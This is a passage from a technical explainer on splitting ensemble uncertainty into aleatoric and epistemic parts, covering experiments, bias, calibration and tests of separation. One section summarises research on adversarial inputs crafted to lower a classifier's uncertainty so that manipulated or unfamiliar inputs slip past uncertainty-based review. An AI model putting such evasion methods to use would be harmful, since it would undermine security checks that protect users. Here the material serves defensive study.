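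This argument relies on the maximum property. It doesn't apply to the entropy terms because EU starts at 0.28 bits instead of 1, which is what Wimmer and colleagues object to. So someone who rejects the maximum property can keep adding the terms without contradiction, but they still have to accept that AU is a guess about noise that changes with the learner's beliefs.

### What happened with more data and more noise

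Wimmer and colleagues then looked at how the terms behave in trained models. For images, they used deep ensembles of ten networks and a Laplace approximation, which trains one network, fits a bell curve around its weights and draws ten models from it. They scaled the terms from 0 to 1 and averaged them over the test images.

In the first experiment, they varied the amount of training data. They expected EU to shrink and AU to approach the true noise from below as the data grew. The table shows the results for the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10.

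| Share of training photos | TU | AU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 2% | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

EU rose at first and then fell. AU fell throughout, to about a fifteenth of its starting value, and accounted for four fifths of the drop in TU. The test photos were the same each time, so their true noise can't have changed. Unless the final networks are badly overconfident, most of the AU at 1% came from ignorance.

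AU started high and fell in three of the four combinations of data set and method. The exception was the Laplace approximation on MNIST, where EU was 0.77 and AU was 0.01 with 1% of the data. The deep ensemble had an EU of 0.02 on the same 1%. Both methods used the same formulas, so the 44-fold difference in EU comes entirely from how they produce their models. These experiments therefore test the training method as much as the formulas.

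A developer who compares an ensemble trained on half the data with one trained on all of it should therefore check AU as well as EU. If AU is noticeably lower with all the data, part of what it measured was a lack of data.

Next, they lowered the resolution to make the images harder to recognise. At 10%, each picture is 3 by 3 pixels. On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble's AU rose as it should, from 0.05 at full resolution to 0.28 at 10% and 0.70 at 5%, while its EU rose from 0.07 to 0.11 and then fell to 0.04. On MNIST, its EU never exceeded 0.012, even where the predictions were very uncertain. The Laplace approximation again behaved differently on MNIST. Its EU rose from 0.06 to 0.47, while its AU fell slightly between 10% and 5%.

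The paper treats the ensembles' low EU as suspicious, on the grounds that noisier data should make the boundaries between classes harder to learn. This is debatable, because shrinking an image removes features, and a model with fewer inputs needs less data. A network trained on tens of thousands of 3-by-3 images may have learned nearly all it can from such images, in which case its EU should be low.

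The third experiment used artificial data with two features, four classes and 6,000 training examples. Wimmer and colleagues moved the classes closer together until they overlapped. They trained a random forest and an ensemble of small networks on bootstrap samples of the data. AU rose with the overlap for both. EU rose for the forest but stayed constant and very low for the networks. Randomly changing the labels of up to 75% of the examples had a similar effect. The networks' EU barely moved, and the forest's rose slightly.

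Jain and Bates's d/(2n) formula helps explain the networks' low EU. With 74 parameters and 6,000 training examples, it gives an average EU of about 0.006 nats, or 0.009 bits out of a possible 2. For a small model that fits the problem well, EU should therefore be tiny, and it should stay about the same as the classes overlap more because the formula doesn't include the amount of noise.

The forest's AU is harder to defend, because it stayed moderate even with 75% of the labels randomised. A likely reason is that a tree ten levels deep can have 1,024 leaves, or about six examples per leaf. Training selects tests that make these small groups look as pure as possible, so the tree understates the noise.

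AU also depended on model size. When Wimmer and colleagues used deeper trees and networks with more hidden units, AU fell considerably, especially for the forest, while accuracy stayed fairly stable and EU changed little. Since the data were the same, at least some of these AU values must have been wrong. The simplest trees were also poorly calibrated, and Wimmer and colleagues recommend always checking accuracy and calibration before interpreting the terms.

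In the last experiment, networks learned to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then received test shapes that were closer and closer to squares. The deep ensemble put most of the added uncertainty into AU, as the paper predicted, and the Laplace approximation put most of it into EU. But a fixed rule determines the label, so the true noise is 0 for any rectangle that isn't exactly square. More training examples near the boundary would reduce the uncertainty, so the Laplace approximation's split is arguably better. It is often hard to say which term should rise, even with synthetic data.

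### EU as a forecast of what more data would remove

Bickford Smith and colleagues explain these results differently. They start from a decision and a loss function, which measures how bad each action is for each outcome. A person's uncertainty is the loss they expect from the best available action, given their beliefs. If the action is to announce class probabilities and the loss is log loss, −log₂ of the probability announced for the label that occurs, then this expected loss is the entropy of the prediction.

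The reducible part of this uncertainty is the entropy now minus the entropy after unlimited further data. It depends on the real source of the data, which examples the developer collects and how the model learns from them. EU is computed only from the model's current beliefs, so it is an estimate of the reducible part. If unlimited data would settle the parameters on a single value, and the model updates by exact Bayesian inference, EU is the estimate with the lowest expected squared error under the model's own beliefs, which may be wrong.

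With the uniform belief about the coin again, TU is 1 bit and EU, the predicted reduction in entropy after unlimited tosses, is 0.28 bits. The actual reduction will be 0 if the coin is fair, because the entropy will stay at 1 bit, and 1 bit if the coin always lands heads, because the entropy will fall to 0. The prediction is right on average for coins from the machine that makes every bias equally often, but even then the reduction for individual coins has a standard deviation of 0.27 bits, almost as large as the prediction.

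More data can also increase uncertainty. Suppose a fair coin lands heads on its first three tosses. Starting from a uniform belief, the predicted probability of heads is now 0.8, with a TU of 0.72 bits and an EU of 0.12. Further tosses will eventually bring TU back up to 1 bit, a rise of 0.28 bits, although the EU implied a fall of 0.12. EU can't indicate a rise in TU because it is never negative.

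Bickford Smith and colleagues measured the error in two settings that allow exact calculation, tosses of a fair coin and draws from a normal distribution. They updated the beliefs on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations and repeated this with 50 random seeds. EU could be far from the eventual reduction when there were few observations, and the error shrank as they added more. If the starting belief about the coin is uniform, the forecast is off by 0.28 bits after one toss, 0.06 bits after ten tosses with five heads, and 0.007 bits after 100 tosses with 50 heads. So EU is least reliable as a forecast when data are scarce, which is when a developer most wants to know whether to collect more.

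The CIFAR-10 results fit this account, although neural networks don't meet its assumptions. When the networks were trained on 1% of the photos, EU implied that TU would fall by 0.23, but it fell by 0.82 once they had the full training set. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that assuming all the uncertainty would disappear would have been more accurate. That forecast would have been off by 0.12, compared with 0.59 for the forecast based on EU.

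In their two exact settings, EU was a better estimate of how much the next observation would reduce uncertainty about the parameters. This may explain why EU is useful for choosing which examples to label even where it is a poor long-term forecast.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) argue in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that calling uncertainty "reducible" is incomplete without saying whether more data, a more flexible model or more computing would reduce it. They trained models on a two-class problem with known label probabilities. Even with 20,000 examples, networks with only one or two hidden units stayed more uncertain than the true probabilities justified. The usual split would treat this excess as noise because more data couldn't remove it, but wider networks did.

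In the same experiments, wide networks trained on 200 examples erred in the opposite direction, nearly memorising the data and becoming too confident. When a network flexible enough for the problem received more data, its uncertainty rose to the correct level as its predictions improved. A change in entropy therefore doesn't show whether a model has got better or worse.

### What EU measures exactly

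EU, the members' average KL divergence from the averaged prediction, still has an exact meaning if one of the members is right and each is equally likely to be the right one. It is then the average reduction in log loss from learning which member is right and using its prediction instead of the averaged one.

Hofman and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the expected fall in loss from learning the true class probabilities. Applying this definition to other loss functions gives other measures.

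On this reading, the coin results make sense. Someone with a uniform belief about the coin's bias expects to lose 1 bit per toss. Learning the exact bias would lower this to 0.72 bits on average, because most biases still leave the toss hard to predict. Someone who knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which, also expects to lose 1 bit, and learning which would lower this to 0. The reduction is larger in the second case, so EU is higher.

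Mutual information is symmetric, so EU is also the information one toss provides about the coin. If the coin has either two heads or two tails, a single toss settles which, and EU is 1 bit. Under the uniform belief, one toss provides only 0.28 bits, and finding the exact bias would take infinitely many tosses. EU is therefore highest where one observation can remove the most ignorance, which makes it useful for choosing data but strange as a measure of how much ignorance there is.

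Wimmer and colleagues concede that the numbers are "clearly correct and meaningful". They disagree with EU's defenders mostly about whether "epistemic" should refer to how much a person doesn't know or to how much that missing knowledge worsens their predictions. The second is usually more relevant to a developer who wants to know how much better the predictions could be. But the calculation includes only the ensemble's members as candidates, so it leaves out any error they all share.

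### Which of the properties are worth requiring

No measure can have both the maximum property and the strict version of the spreading property. We can show this by starting with the uniform belief about the coin and replacing each possible probability of heads, p, with a gamble that gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average of the gamble is still p, so this spreads belief around the same average. The result is the belief that the coin has two heads or two tails. Strict spreading requires EU to be higher for this belief than for the uniform one, but the maximum property requires it to be highest for the uniform one.

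One of the two properties must be dropped, and the case for keeping the maximum property is weaker. Sale and colleagues describe it as "not without controversy", particularly in statistics and decision theory. The alternative measures they propose, which use variance instead of entropy, don't have it either. For the coin, total uncertainty is the variance of the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the probability of heads. The uniform belief has a total of 0.25, of which 0.167 is aleatoric and 0.083 epistemic. The belief that the coin has either two heads or two tails has the same total, but all of it is epistemic. Variance therefore ranks the two beliefs by epistemic uncertainty in the same order as entropy does, and it still attributes two thirds of the uncertainty to noise when the person knows nothing about the coin.

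Variance does have the shifting property, because moving every probability by the same amount leaves their variance unchanged. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) defends this property because epistemic uncertainty should depend on how widely belief is spread, wherever it is centred. Toure and Stephens take the opposite view, because variance shrinks for rare classes.

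Suppose two members put a patient's risk of a rare disease at 0.1% and 2.1%, and two others put the chance of rain at 50% and 52%. Both pairs differ by two percentage points, so their variances are equal. But one disease estimate is 21 times the other, and the members disagree about whether the disease is almost ruled out. EU is 0.0081 bits for the disease and 0.0003 bits for the rain, so by this measure the first disagreement is about 28 times as large.

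Some proposals do not always satisfy even the weak spreading property. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) presents a framework in which some spreads that keep the average the same reduce total uncertainty.

Alamri and colleagues start from the loss function rather than a list of properties. Each strictly proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest only when the forecast gives the true probabilities, produces its own disagreement term. They prove that this term has the shifting property only if the loss is quadratic, as squared error is. With two classes, a quadratic loss also limits the penalty for giving weight to an outcome that almost never happens, while under log loss that penalty grows without limit. Requiring the shifting property therefore also affects how much mistakes about rare events count.

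## Errors that all members share, and unfamiliar or manipulated inputs

Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is the average loss that a developer would avoid by learning which ensemble member is right, assuming that one is. Often none is, because all the members learned from the same data with the same kind of model. EU depends only on how the members differ, so a mistake they all make adds nothing to it. A shared error can therefore cause ignorance to be counted as aleatoric uncertainty, or leave the total uncertainty low for an unfamiliar or manipulated input.

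### When ignorance looks like noise

Suppose the true probability that a photo shows a cat is 0.95. The developer trained the app's five networks with strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages them from memorising the training photos. The penalty also pulls every network's predictions towards 50/50, so they give cat probabilities of 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72.

The true noise is only 0.29 bits, but TU and AU are both 0.88 bits and EU is 0.0007 bits, which makes the photo look more ambiguous than it is and more training look pointless. The averaged prediction has an expected log loss of 0.58 bits, half of which is avoidable. Weaker regularisation could remove the avoidable half, and so could more data if it reduced the relative weight of the penalty.

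Adding members wouldn't help, because each new one would train under the same penalty. Resampling the data wouldn't help much either. Stronger regularisation usually makes members more alike, so it can lower epistemic uncertainty (EU) while making the shared error worse.

Members can also all be overconfident. If all five give cat a probability of 0.99 when the true probability is 0.70, TU and AU are 0.08 bits and EU is 0, so none of the three terms can be used to detect the error. The true noise is 0.88 bits, and the avoidable loss is 1.12 bits, almost four times as large as before.

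### Noise, bias and variance

Jiménez and colleagues describe the problem with a standard result from statistics, which splits a model's expected loss into noise, bias and variance. It holds for any strictly proper loss. For log loss it is

expected loss = H(p) + KL(p‖c) + average of KL(c‖p̂)

where p is the true label distribution and p̂ is the prediction of one trained model. The averages run over all the training sets and random seeds that the developer might have used. The central prediction c comes from averaging the models' log probabilities and rescaling the result to add up to 1.

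H(p) is the true noise. KL(p‖c) is the bias, or how far the typical prediction is from the truth. The last term is the variance, or how far individual models are from the typical one. If the five members above are representative, the noise and the bias are each 0.29 bits, and the variance is under 0.001 bits.

EU estimates only the variance. The two aren't identical, because EU uses the plain average of the probabilities and reverses the KL divergence, but they are close when members nearly agree. No formula can calculate the bias from the members' predictions alone, because the bias depends on p.

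Jiménez and colleagues list five sources of epistemic uncertainty. Whether disagreement can reveal each one depends on how the developer built the ensemble.

| Source | Cause | Can disagreement reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | No setting of the model gives the true probabilities | Not if all members are the same kind of model |
| Estimation bias | Training systematically misses the best setting, for instance because of regularisation | Not if all members train the same way |
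| Data uncertainty | Another training sample would have given another model | Partly, if members train on resampled data |
| Procedural uncertainty | Another random seed would have given another model | Yes, if members have different seeds |
| Distributional uncertainty | New inputs differ from the training inputs | Only if members happen to extrapolate differently |

Some researchers think estimation bias deserves more attention than it gets. A large enough neural network can represent almost any function, so its approximation error should be small. But developers always have finite data and need some regularisation to learn from it.

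Their main demonstration uses regression. They generated points from a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left with almost no noise, and is smooth on the right with a lot of noise. A deep ensemble of ten networks learned to predict the height of the curve and the variance of the noise around it. On the left, the networks smoothed over some of the oscillations. The ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty there was high and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low, when aleatoric should have been low and epistemic high.

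This happens because the training loss rewards a network for predicting how far the points lie from its own curve. The expected value of the learned variance is therefore

(true curve − predicted curve)² + true noise variance

Suppose the true curve is at 1, the data have no noise, and the network predicts 0. The learned variance is then 1, and all of it comes from the network's error.

To measure how much the predictions actually vary, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 new data sets and trained ten networks on each. With 100 points per data set, the variance across these networks averaged 0.041, while the deep ensemble's epistemic estimate was only 0.007 and a bootstrap ensemble's was 0.006. The deep ensemble's curve was off by 0.147 on average, and the square of that error, about 0.022, is three times its epistemic estimate. With 500 points, the epistemic estimate fell to 0.004, but the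 average error was still 0.100. The networks agreed more closely but still fit the left side of the curve poorly.

The split into noise, bias and variance carries over to classification because log loss is strictly proper, but the effect of errors on the noise estimate does not. A regression network has a separate output for noise, which its errors can only inflate on average. A classifier has no such output, so its AU comes from the same probabilities as its prediction. A shared error therefore raises AU if it moves those probabilities towards 50/50 and lowers AU if it moves them away.

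The nearest equivalent of the smoothed curve is a classifier that doesn't distinguish between two kinds of photo. Suppose half of a batch has a true cat probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.45, and every member gives 0.70 for all of them. AU is then 0.88 bits, while the true noise averages only 0.64 bits, because AU also includes the difference between the two kinds of photo.

Jiménez and colleagues advise treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the uncertainty that better knowledge could remove, and checking separately for bias using held-out data or experts. This is sensible, but the bound isn't strict for an averaged prediction. Two members at 0.1 and 0.9 give an epistemic estimate of 0.53 bits. If the true probability is 0.5, their average is already exactly right, so better knowledge would remove nothing.

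### Epistemic calibration

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, replies that an ensemble's spread can still be trustworthy if it passes a test. An ordinary calibration test takes all the photos with an averaged prediction of, say, 0.70 and checks whether 70% of them show cats. Hoarau's condition, *epistemic calibration*, uses finer groups, in which all photos have the same full set of members' predictions, and requires the share of cats in every group to match that group's averaged prediction.

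An ensemble can pass the ordinary calibration test, which groups inputs by the average prediction, but fail a finer test that groups them by each member's prediction. Suppose both members of a two-member ensemble give a 0.70 probability of "cat" for some photos, while for an equal number of others one gives 0.5 and the other 0.9. The average is 0.70 for every photo. If cats make up 60% of the first group and 80% of the second, the overall share is 70%, as predicted, but the average prediction is too high for the first group and too low for the second.

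Hoarau measures epistemic uncertainty by the variance of the members' probabilities instead of mutual information, and considers only two classes. The condition is equivalent to requiring that the members' average squared distance from the group's true share equal their variance. For example, if two members give the photos in a group cat probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, their variance is 0.01. If 70% of the photos show cats, each member is off by 0.1, so the average squared distance is also 0.01. If 95% show cats, the average squared distance is 0.0725 and the ensemble fails the condition.

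Hoarau uses this definition to derive what the paper calls an impossibility theorem. In an epistemically calibrated ensemble, the spread of the members gives no information about the label beyond what the averaged prediction gives, so it can't reveal bias. Hoarau presents this as complementary to the argument of Jiménez and colleagues, in that bias prevents a full estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but a model's reported spread can be trusted locally wherever the calibration condition holds.

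The two positions are compatible mainly because they define the correct prediction differently. In the batch that mixes photos with true probabilities of 0.95 and 0.45, exactly 70% show cats. The ensemble passes Hoarau's test with a variance of 0, even though its prediction for every photo is off by 0.25. Jiménez and colleagues would call this error bias, but Hoarau's test doesn't count it because it compares predictions with the frequency in the group.

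The condition also constrains the size of the spread less than its name suggests. Hoarau's proof splits the members' average squared distance from the true share into their variance plus the squared error of their average. The variance then appears on both sides of the equation and cancels. If half the photos in a group show cats, two members at 0.1 and 0.9 pass, and so do two members at 0.45 and 0.55, although the first pair's variance is 64 times as large. An ensemble can therefore pass with the wrong amount of disagreement, as long as its averaged predictions are right for these fine groups.

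Few photos get the same set of predictions, so Hoarau clusters similar sets and averages the mismatch over the clusters. On artificial data with two overlapping classes, this estimate came close to the true value with about 200 clusters and 10,000 labelled test examples. Bayesian logistic regression, whose assumptions fit those data, was almost perfectly calibrated by this measure, and a random forest had the largest mismatch among the ensembles and Bayesian models. On CIFAR-10, split into ten two-class tasks, the forest's mismatch was 0.03 to 0.04, while a deep ensemble's was 0.01 or less.

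The measured mismatch may overstate the forest's error. A true mismatch of 0.04 would mean that the forest's averaged prediction was typically off by about 0.2 within a group, but its ordinary calibration error was between 0.01 and 0.04. Clustering can produce a mismatch by itself because trees disagree in different ways on different photos. Averaging each tree's predictions over a cluster cancels much of that disagreement, while the average variance still includes it.

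A labelled test of this kind, or an ordinary calibration test, would expose the error of the ensemble that predicts 0.70 for photos with a true probability of 0.95, provided the test set contains enough of these photos. Neither test can detect errors on kinds of input that the test set lacks.

### Agreement far from the training data

Whether EU rises on out-of-distribution inputs depends on how each kind of model extrapolates. Many developers hope it will rise because nothing makes the members agree on such inputs, but nothing makes them disagree either.

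A decision tree's prediction stays constant beyond the range of its training data. Suppose a forest classifies pets by weight, and in the training data all cats weigh 3 to 6 kg and all dogs 10 to 40 kg. Four trees trained on different bootstrap samples put the boundary at 7.5, 7.8, 8.2 and 9 kg. For an 8 kg animal, two trees assign probability 1 to dog and two assign probability 1 to cat, so EU is 1 bit. For a 200 kg pony, every tree assigns probability 1 to dog, because the pony falls in the same leaf as a 40 kg dog, and EU is 0. Bootstrapping moves the boundaries between classes, so the trees disagree near those boundaries and agree beyond the range of the data. Flagging any input with a feature outside its training range would catch the pony, but would miss an unusual combination of values that are each within range.

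Neural networks can become more confident as inputs move further from the training data. In a network built from the common ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, the raw class scores eventually change at a constant rate along any straight line away from the data. Suppose two members have learned the same boundary between dog and cat, and the gap between the two class scores grows by 0.8 per unit of distance from that boundary in one member and by 1.2 in the other. At a distance of 1, they give dog probabilities of 0.69 and 0.77, and EU is 0.006 bits. At a distance of 10, both probabilities exceed 0.999 and EU is about 0.0001 bits. EU falls even though the members' raw scores have moved further apart, because softmax turns both large gaps into probabilities close to 1.

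Ensemble members often learn similar decision boundaries, which limits how much they disagree. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*. Gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the loss fastest, so it starts with the features that correlate most strongly with the labels. Networks with different seeds tend to settle on the same features, and training rarely finds solutions that use other features, even if those solutions fit the data just as well.

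One test used two interlocking crescents of points, a problem small enough to sample the Bayesian posterior with a slow but very accurate method. That method showed high epistemic uncertainty in two corners far from both the data and the boundary. Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and two other common methods missed it.

One remedy is to search deliberately for networks that disagree. For each new input, the method starts from a trained network and searches, once per class, for weights that shift the prediction toward that class while keeping the training loss almost as low. If a search succeeds, the training data don't determine the answer. On the crescents, this method's result came closest to that of the accurate method, but every new input needs its own searches.

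The method was also tested on ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar photos that ordinary classifiers tend to label with high confidence. In this test, the uncertainty score was disagreement with one chosen network instead of mutual information. Results were measured by AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar photo scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing. The searches reached 0.753, and an ensemble of separately trained networks of different sizes reached 0.709. An ensemble that shared one network and retrained only the last layer reached 0.562, worse than the 0.626 from a single network's own entropy. The members of such an ensemble use the same features, so they all miss whatever those features fail to capture.

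Training networks separately can reduce confident errors far from the data. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) compressed digit images to two dimensions, turned points in that space back into images, and mapped a classifier's uncertainty about them. With Monte Carlo dropout on one network, the map had "holes" far from the data, where the network confidently labelled meaningless shapes as digits. Combining several dropout networks with different starting weights removed some of the holes, but Smith and Gal warned that even this mixture might not match the true posterior.

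### Manipulated inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier misclassify it. Smith and Gal suspected that adversarial images lie away from the natural images a network was trained on. If so, EU should detect them, while TU should also wrongly flag natural images that are merely ambiguous.

Their experiments with digits supported the second part. An image halfway between two digits had high entropy whether they blended the pixels or produced a realistic in-between shape. Mutual information peaked only for the pixel-blended images, which were unlike anything in the training data.

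They then tested detection on photos of cats and dogs, with Monte Carlo dropout and three standard attacks at two strengths. Mutual information separated altered photos from the rest with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.73. Entropy scored between 0.05 and 0.48, always worse than guessing, because the attacks made the network unusually confident. (Anyone who had known this could have flagged the *most* confident photos instead. Against the attack for which mutual information reached 0.73, that would have scored 0.93.)

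Smith and Gal also noted a weakness in using EU to detect attacks. EU can't exceed TU, so an attack that makes the averaged prediction confident also forces EU down. With two classes, pushing the averaged probability of the wrong class to 0.99 limits EU to 0.08 bits. An attacker may therefore defeat the detector without trying to. Smith and Gal didn't claim that dropout was a convincing defence, but they hoped that better uncertainty estimates would make networks harder to fool.

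*The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (Grosse, Smith and colleagues, 2018) showed with a related kind of Bayesian classifier that confidence and uncertainty can both look normal when the output is wrong. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) found that epistemic measures were worse than total and aleatoric ones at detecting a simple one-step attack, but best at detecting a stronger attack with many steps.

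In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) reported several errors in Smith and Gal's code. It applied softmax twice, cropped some comparison images incorrectly, and let information about the rest of a test batch affect each prediction. After they corrected these errors, detection on the cats and dogs was no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

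Feng and colleagues also ran their own tests on Bayesian networks, using total uncertainty. Half of the test images were clean and half were altered. The detector rejected the most uncertain images first, and accuracy on the remaining images was averaged over all rejection rates. Perfect detection would give 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and rejecting all the clean images first 12.5%. On CIFAR-10, the average fell to 20–23% under an attack that targeted only the label and to about 20% under one that also targeted the uncertainty, which means the detector was mostly rejecting clean images.

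The one partial exception was the accurate sampling method that Schweighofer and colleagues had used as their reference. It averaged 60% on MNIST under the combined attack, while the faster methods fell to between 18% and 27%. This gives some support to Smith and Gal's hope that better uncertainty estimates make attacks harder. But the same method fell to 41% on photos of clothing, and it is too slow for large networks.

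Attackers can disguise unfamiliar inputs in the same way. Feng and colleagues altered photos of house numbers to lower a CIFAR-10 network's uncertainty about them. Average accuracy, with all the house numbers counted as errors, fell from around 80% to 15%. These tests used TU, but the result also matters for EU, because an attack that drives TU close to 0 also drives EU close to 0.

In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) manipulated images to change the entropy of predictions from a small Bayesian network trained on digits. Before the attack, entropy was low for digits and high for images of letters. The attack nearly removed this difference, so keeping only the images with the lowest entropy no longer selected the digits. Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering that of letters. An attacker could raise entropy to flood human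 reviewers with harmless cases, or lower it so that bad inputs avoid review.

Keeping the model secret protects it only sometimes. In a regression task on wine quality, attackers who didn't know the network's architecture could still steer its predictions and uncertainty about as well as those who did. In a simpler artificial task, attackers with different data and prior assumptions failed to raise the uncertainty at any attack strength Arce and colleagues tried.

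*USAD* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its method combines uncertainty with a statistical test and detects several standard attacks almost perfectly once the alterations are large enough. Against one attack, its score rose from 0.20 out of 1 for the smallest alterations to 0.96 for alterations three times as large. But these attacks target the label, so the scores don't show how well the method would detect attacks that also target the uncertainty.

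*AdROD* (2026) tested a defense against such an attacker. The defense protects the object detectors of self-driving cars by generating many different versions of a detector and using their disagreement to choose its output. The attacker designed printed patches to hide objects from the detectors and to reduce the disagreement about those objects. Trying to reduce disagreement didn't make the attack stronger, and when the attacker put too much weight on it, the patches became worse at hiding objects even from an ordinary detector. This suggests that deliberately varied members are harder to fool all at once than networks that differ only in their seeds. However, the test covers one system and one family of attacks, and the system measures the variance of detection scores, not mutual information.

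A developer who expects attackers should therefore test the ensemble against attacks designed to lower its uncertainty, as Feng and colleagues recommend. Inputs with low epistemic uncertainty should still go through other security checks.

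## Testing whether the two terms separate on real data

If AU measures noise and EU measures a lack of knowledge, then changing either one should change only the term that measures it. The table lists six tests of this in the order in which to run them.

| Test | Result if the terms separate | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correlate AU with EU across test inputs | The two rankings differ clearly | A correlation near 1 |
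| Train on more and more data | EU falls and AU settles at the true noise | AU keeps moving with EU |
| Flip a known share of labels | AU rises to the known noise and EU barely changes | AU misses the known value, or EU rises with it |
| Leave one class out of training | EU picks out that class better than AU does | AU does as well or better |
| Use synthetic data with known class probabilities | AU matches the true noise and EU the avoidable loss | EU is low where the avoidable loss is high |
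| Use images labelled by many annotators | AU follows the annotators' disagreement more closely than EU does | EU follows it as closely as AU |

The number of ensemble members and the size of the networks should stay fixed throughout, because both affect epistemic uncertainty. Each test also needs a few repeats with new random seeds to show how much the results vary by chance.

### What a correlation between AU and EU means

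The correlation test needs no retraining. The developer ranks the test inputs by AU and by EU, then computes the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) made the rank correlation between AU and EU central to the debate. The paper compares 19 reimplemented uncertainty methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of them, including deep ensembles, produce a second-order distribution, so the entropy formulas apply to them. On ImageNet, the correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them.

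They concluded that the formulas don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice. Part of the correlation between the two terms comes from the data, because ambiguous photos are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so the networks have less experience with them. To estimate this part, they correlated human annotators' disagreement about each photo with the models' epistemic uncertainty, computed by a related split. That correlation was at most 0.45, so they attributed the rest of the correlation between the two terms to the formulas.

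They also found that the entropy of a single ordinary network had a correlation of only 0.15 with a score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a photo's internal features lie from those of the training classes. The Mahalanobis score was the best at detecting corrupted photos and was unrelated to annotator disagreement.

The estimate of 0.45 is probably too low for the correlation between EU and the true noise, because annotator disagreement measures that noise only roughly, which weakens the correlation. If annotator disagreement had a correlation of 0.5 with the true noise, and its errors were unrelated to EU, then a correlation of 0.9 between the true noise and EU would appear as 0.45. For almost all the methods, even the best score had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with annotator disagreement, so 0.45 is near the top of that range.

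The pair with a correlation of 0.15 shows that two useful scores can be nearly unrelated. But a low correlation doesn't prove that either score is right, since random numbers would be uncorrelated with AU. On ordinary ImageNet photos, the Mahalanobis score couldn't distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. It had been trained on the same kind and strength of corruption used in the test, and its lead disappeared when the corruption was one level stronger.

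Some correlation also comes from the entropy scale itself. Take two classes, and suppose the gap between the two raw class scores varies across members with variance s². Near a cat probability of p, a small change in the gap changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much, so the variance of the probability is p²(1 − p)²s². Dividing by 2p(1 − p), as in the earlier approximation, gives

EU ≈ p(1 − p)s²/2 nats

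If s² were the same for every photo, the members' raw scores would vary equally on every photo, but EU would still be highest at p = 0.5 and fall as p approached 0 or 1, just as AU does. The rank correlation between EU and AU would then be 1. A small ensemble also makes the two terms correlate when AU is low.

The correct aleatoric and epistemic values can themselves be correlated. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) measured this correlation for regression. It kept the inputs of 13 real data sets and generated new target values from known random functions with known noise. This made it possible to compute the correct noise for each input, and how much the functions still plausible given the training data differed at that input. These two correct values had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The correlation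 was slightly lower between a deep ensemble's two estimates (0.36) and between a bootstrap ensemble's (0.35).

The comparison is less favourable if epistemic uncertainty includes the predictor's own systematic error. By that definition, the correlation between the deep ensemble's estimates was 0.10 higher than the correlation between the correct values. Wizgall and colleagues, including Mucsányi, still conclude that excess correlation is less severe than the 2024 benchmark suggested, at least when epistemic uncertainty means the spread of plausible functions. They also found that the methods with the least excess correlation weren't necessarily the most accurate. These figures come from regression networks, which have a separate output for noise, so they don't carry over directly to AU and EU computed from class probabilities.

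For classification, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues used CIFAR-10H in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026). This dataset has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photos. They treated the share of annotators choosing each class as its true probability, so the true noise is the entropy of those shares, and the avoidable loss (the *regret*) is the KL divergence of the network's prediction from them. Noise and regret had a correlation of 0.87 on CIFAR-10H and up to 0.62 on a collection of other image sets with several labels per image.

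Overconfidence on ambiguous photos can produce such a correlation. Suppose a network gives cat a probability of 0.99 for two photos. If all annotators call the first one a cat, the noise is 0 and the regret is 0.01 bits. If only 80% call the second one a cat, the noise is 0.72 bits and the regret is 0.62 bits. But this overconfidence needn't produce the 0.87 correlation between EU and AU, because all the members may share it, and EU doesn't include shared errors.

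The correlation also depends on which inputs are in the test set. Baur, Samek and Ma (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification*, tested 13 methods on X-rays labelled for 14 conditions. For deep ensembles of ResNet-18s, the correlation was negative on a test set in which half the images had been artificially degraded, but above 0.3 on a set of images selected for having at least one label marked as uncertain.

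If the correlation is near 1, AU and EU rank the test inputs almost identically, so a rule that treats high-AU inputs differently from high-EU inputs has little basis for distinguishing them. The developer should run the other tests before deciding whether the formulas, the training or the data caused the high correlation.

### Adding training data

The developer varies the lack of knowledge by training ensembles on increasing shares of the data, then computes the average AU and EU on a fixed test set. As the share grows, EU should fall and AU should level off at the test set's true noise level.

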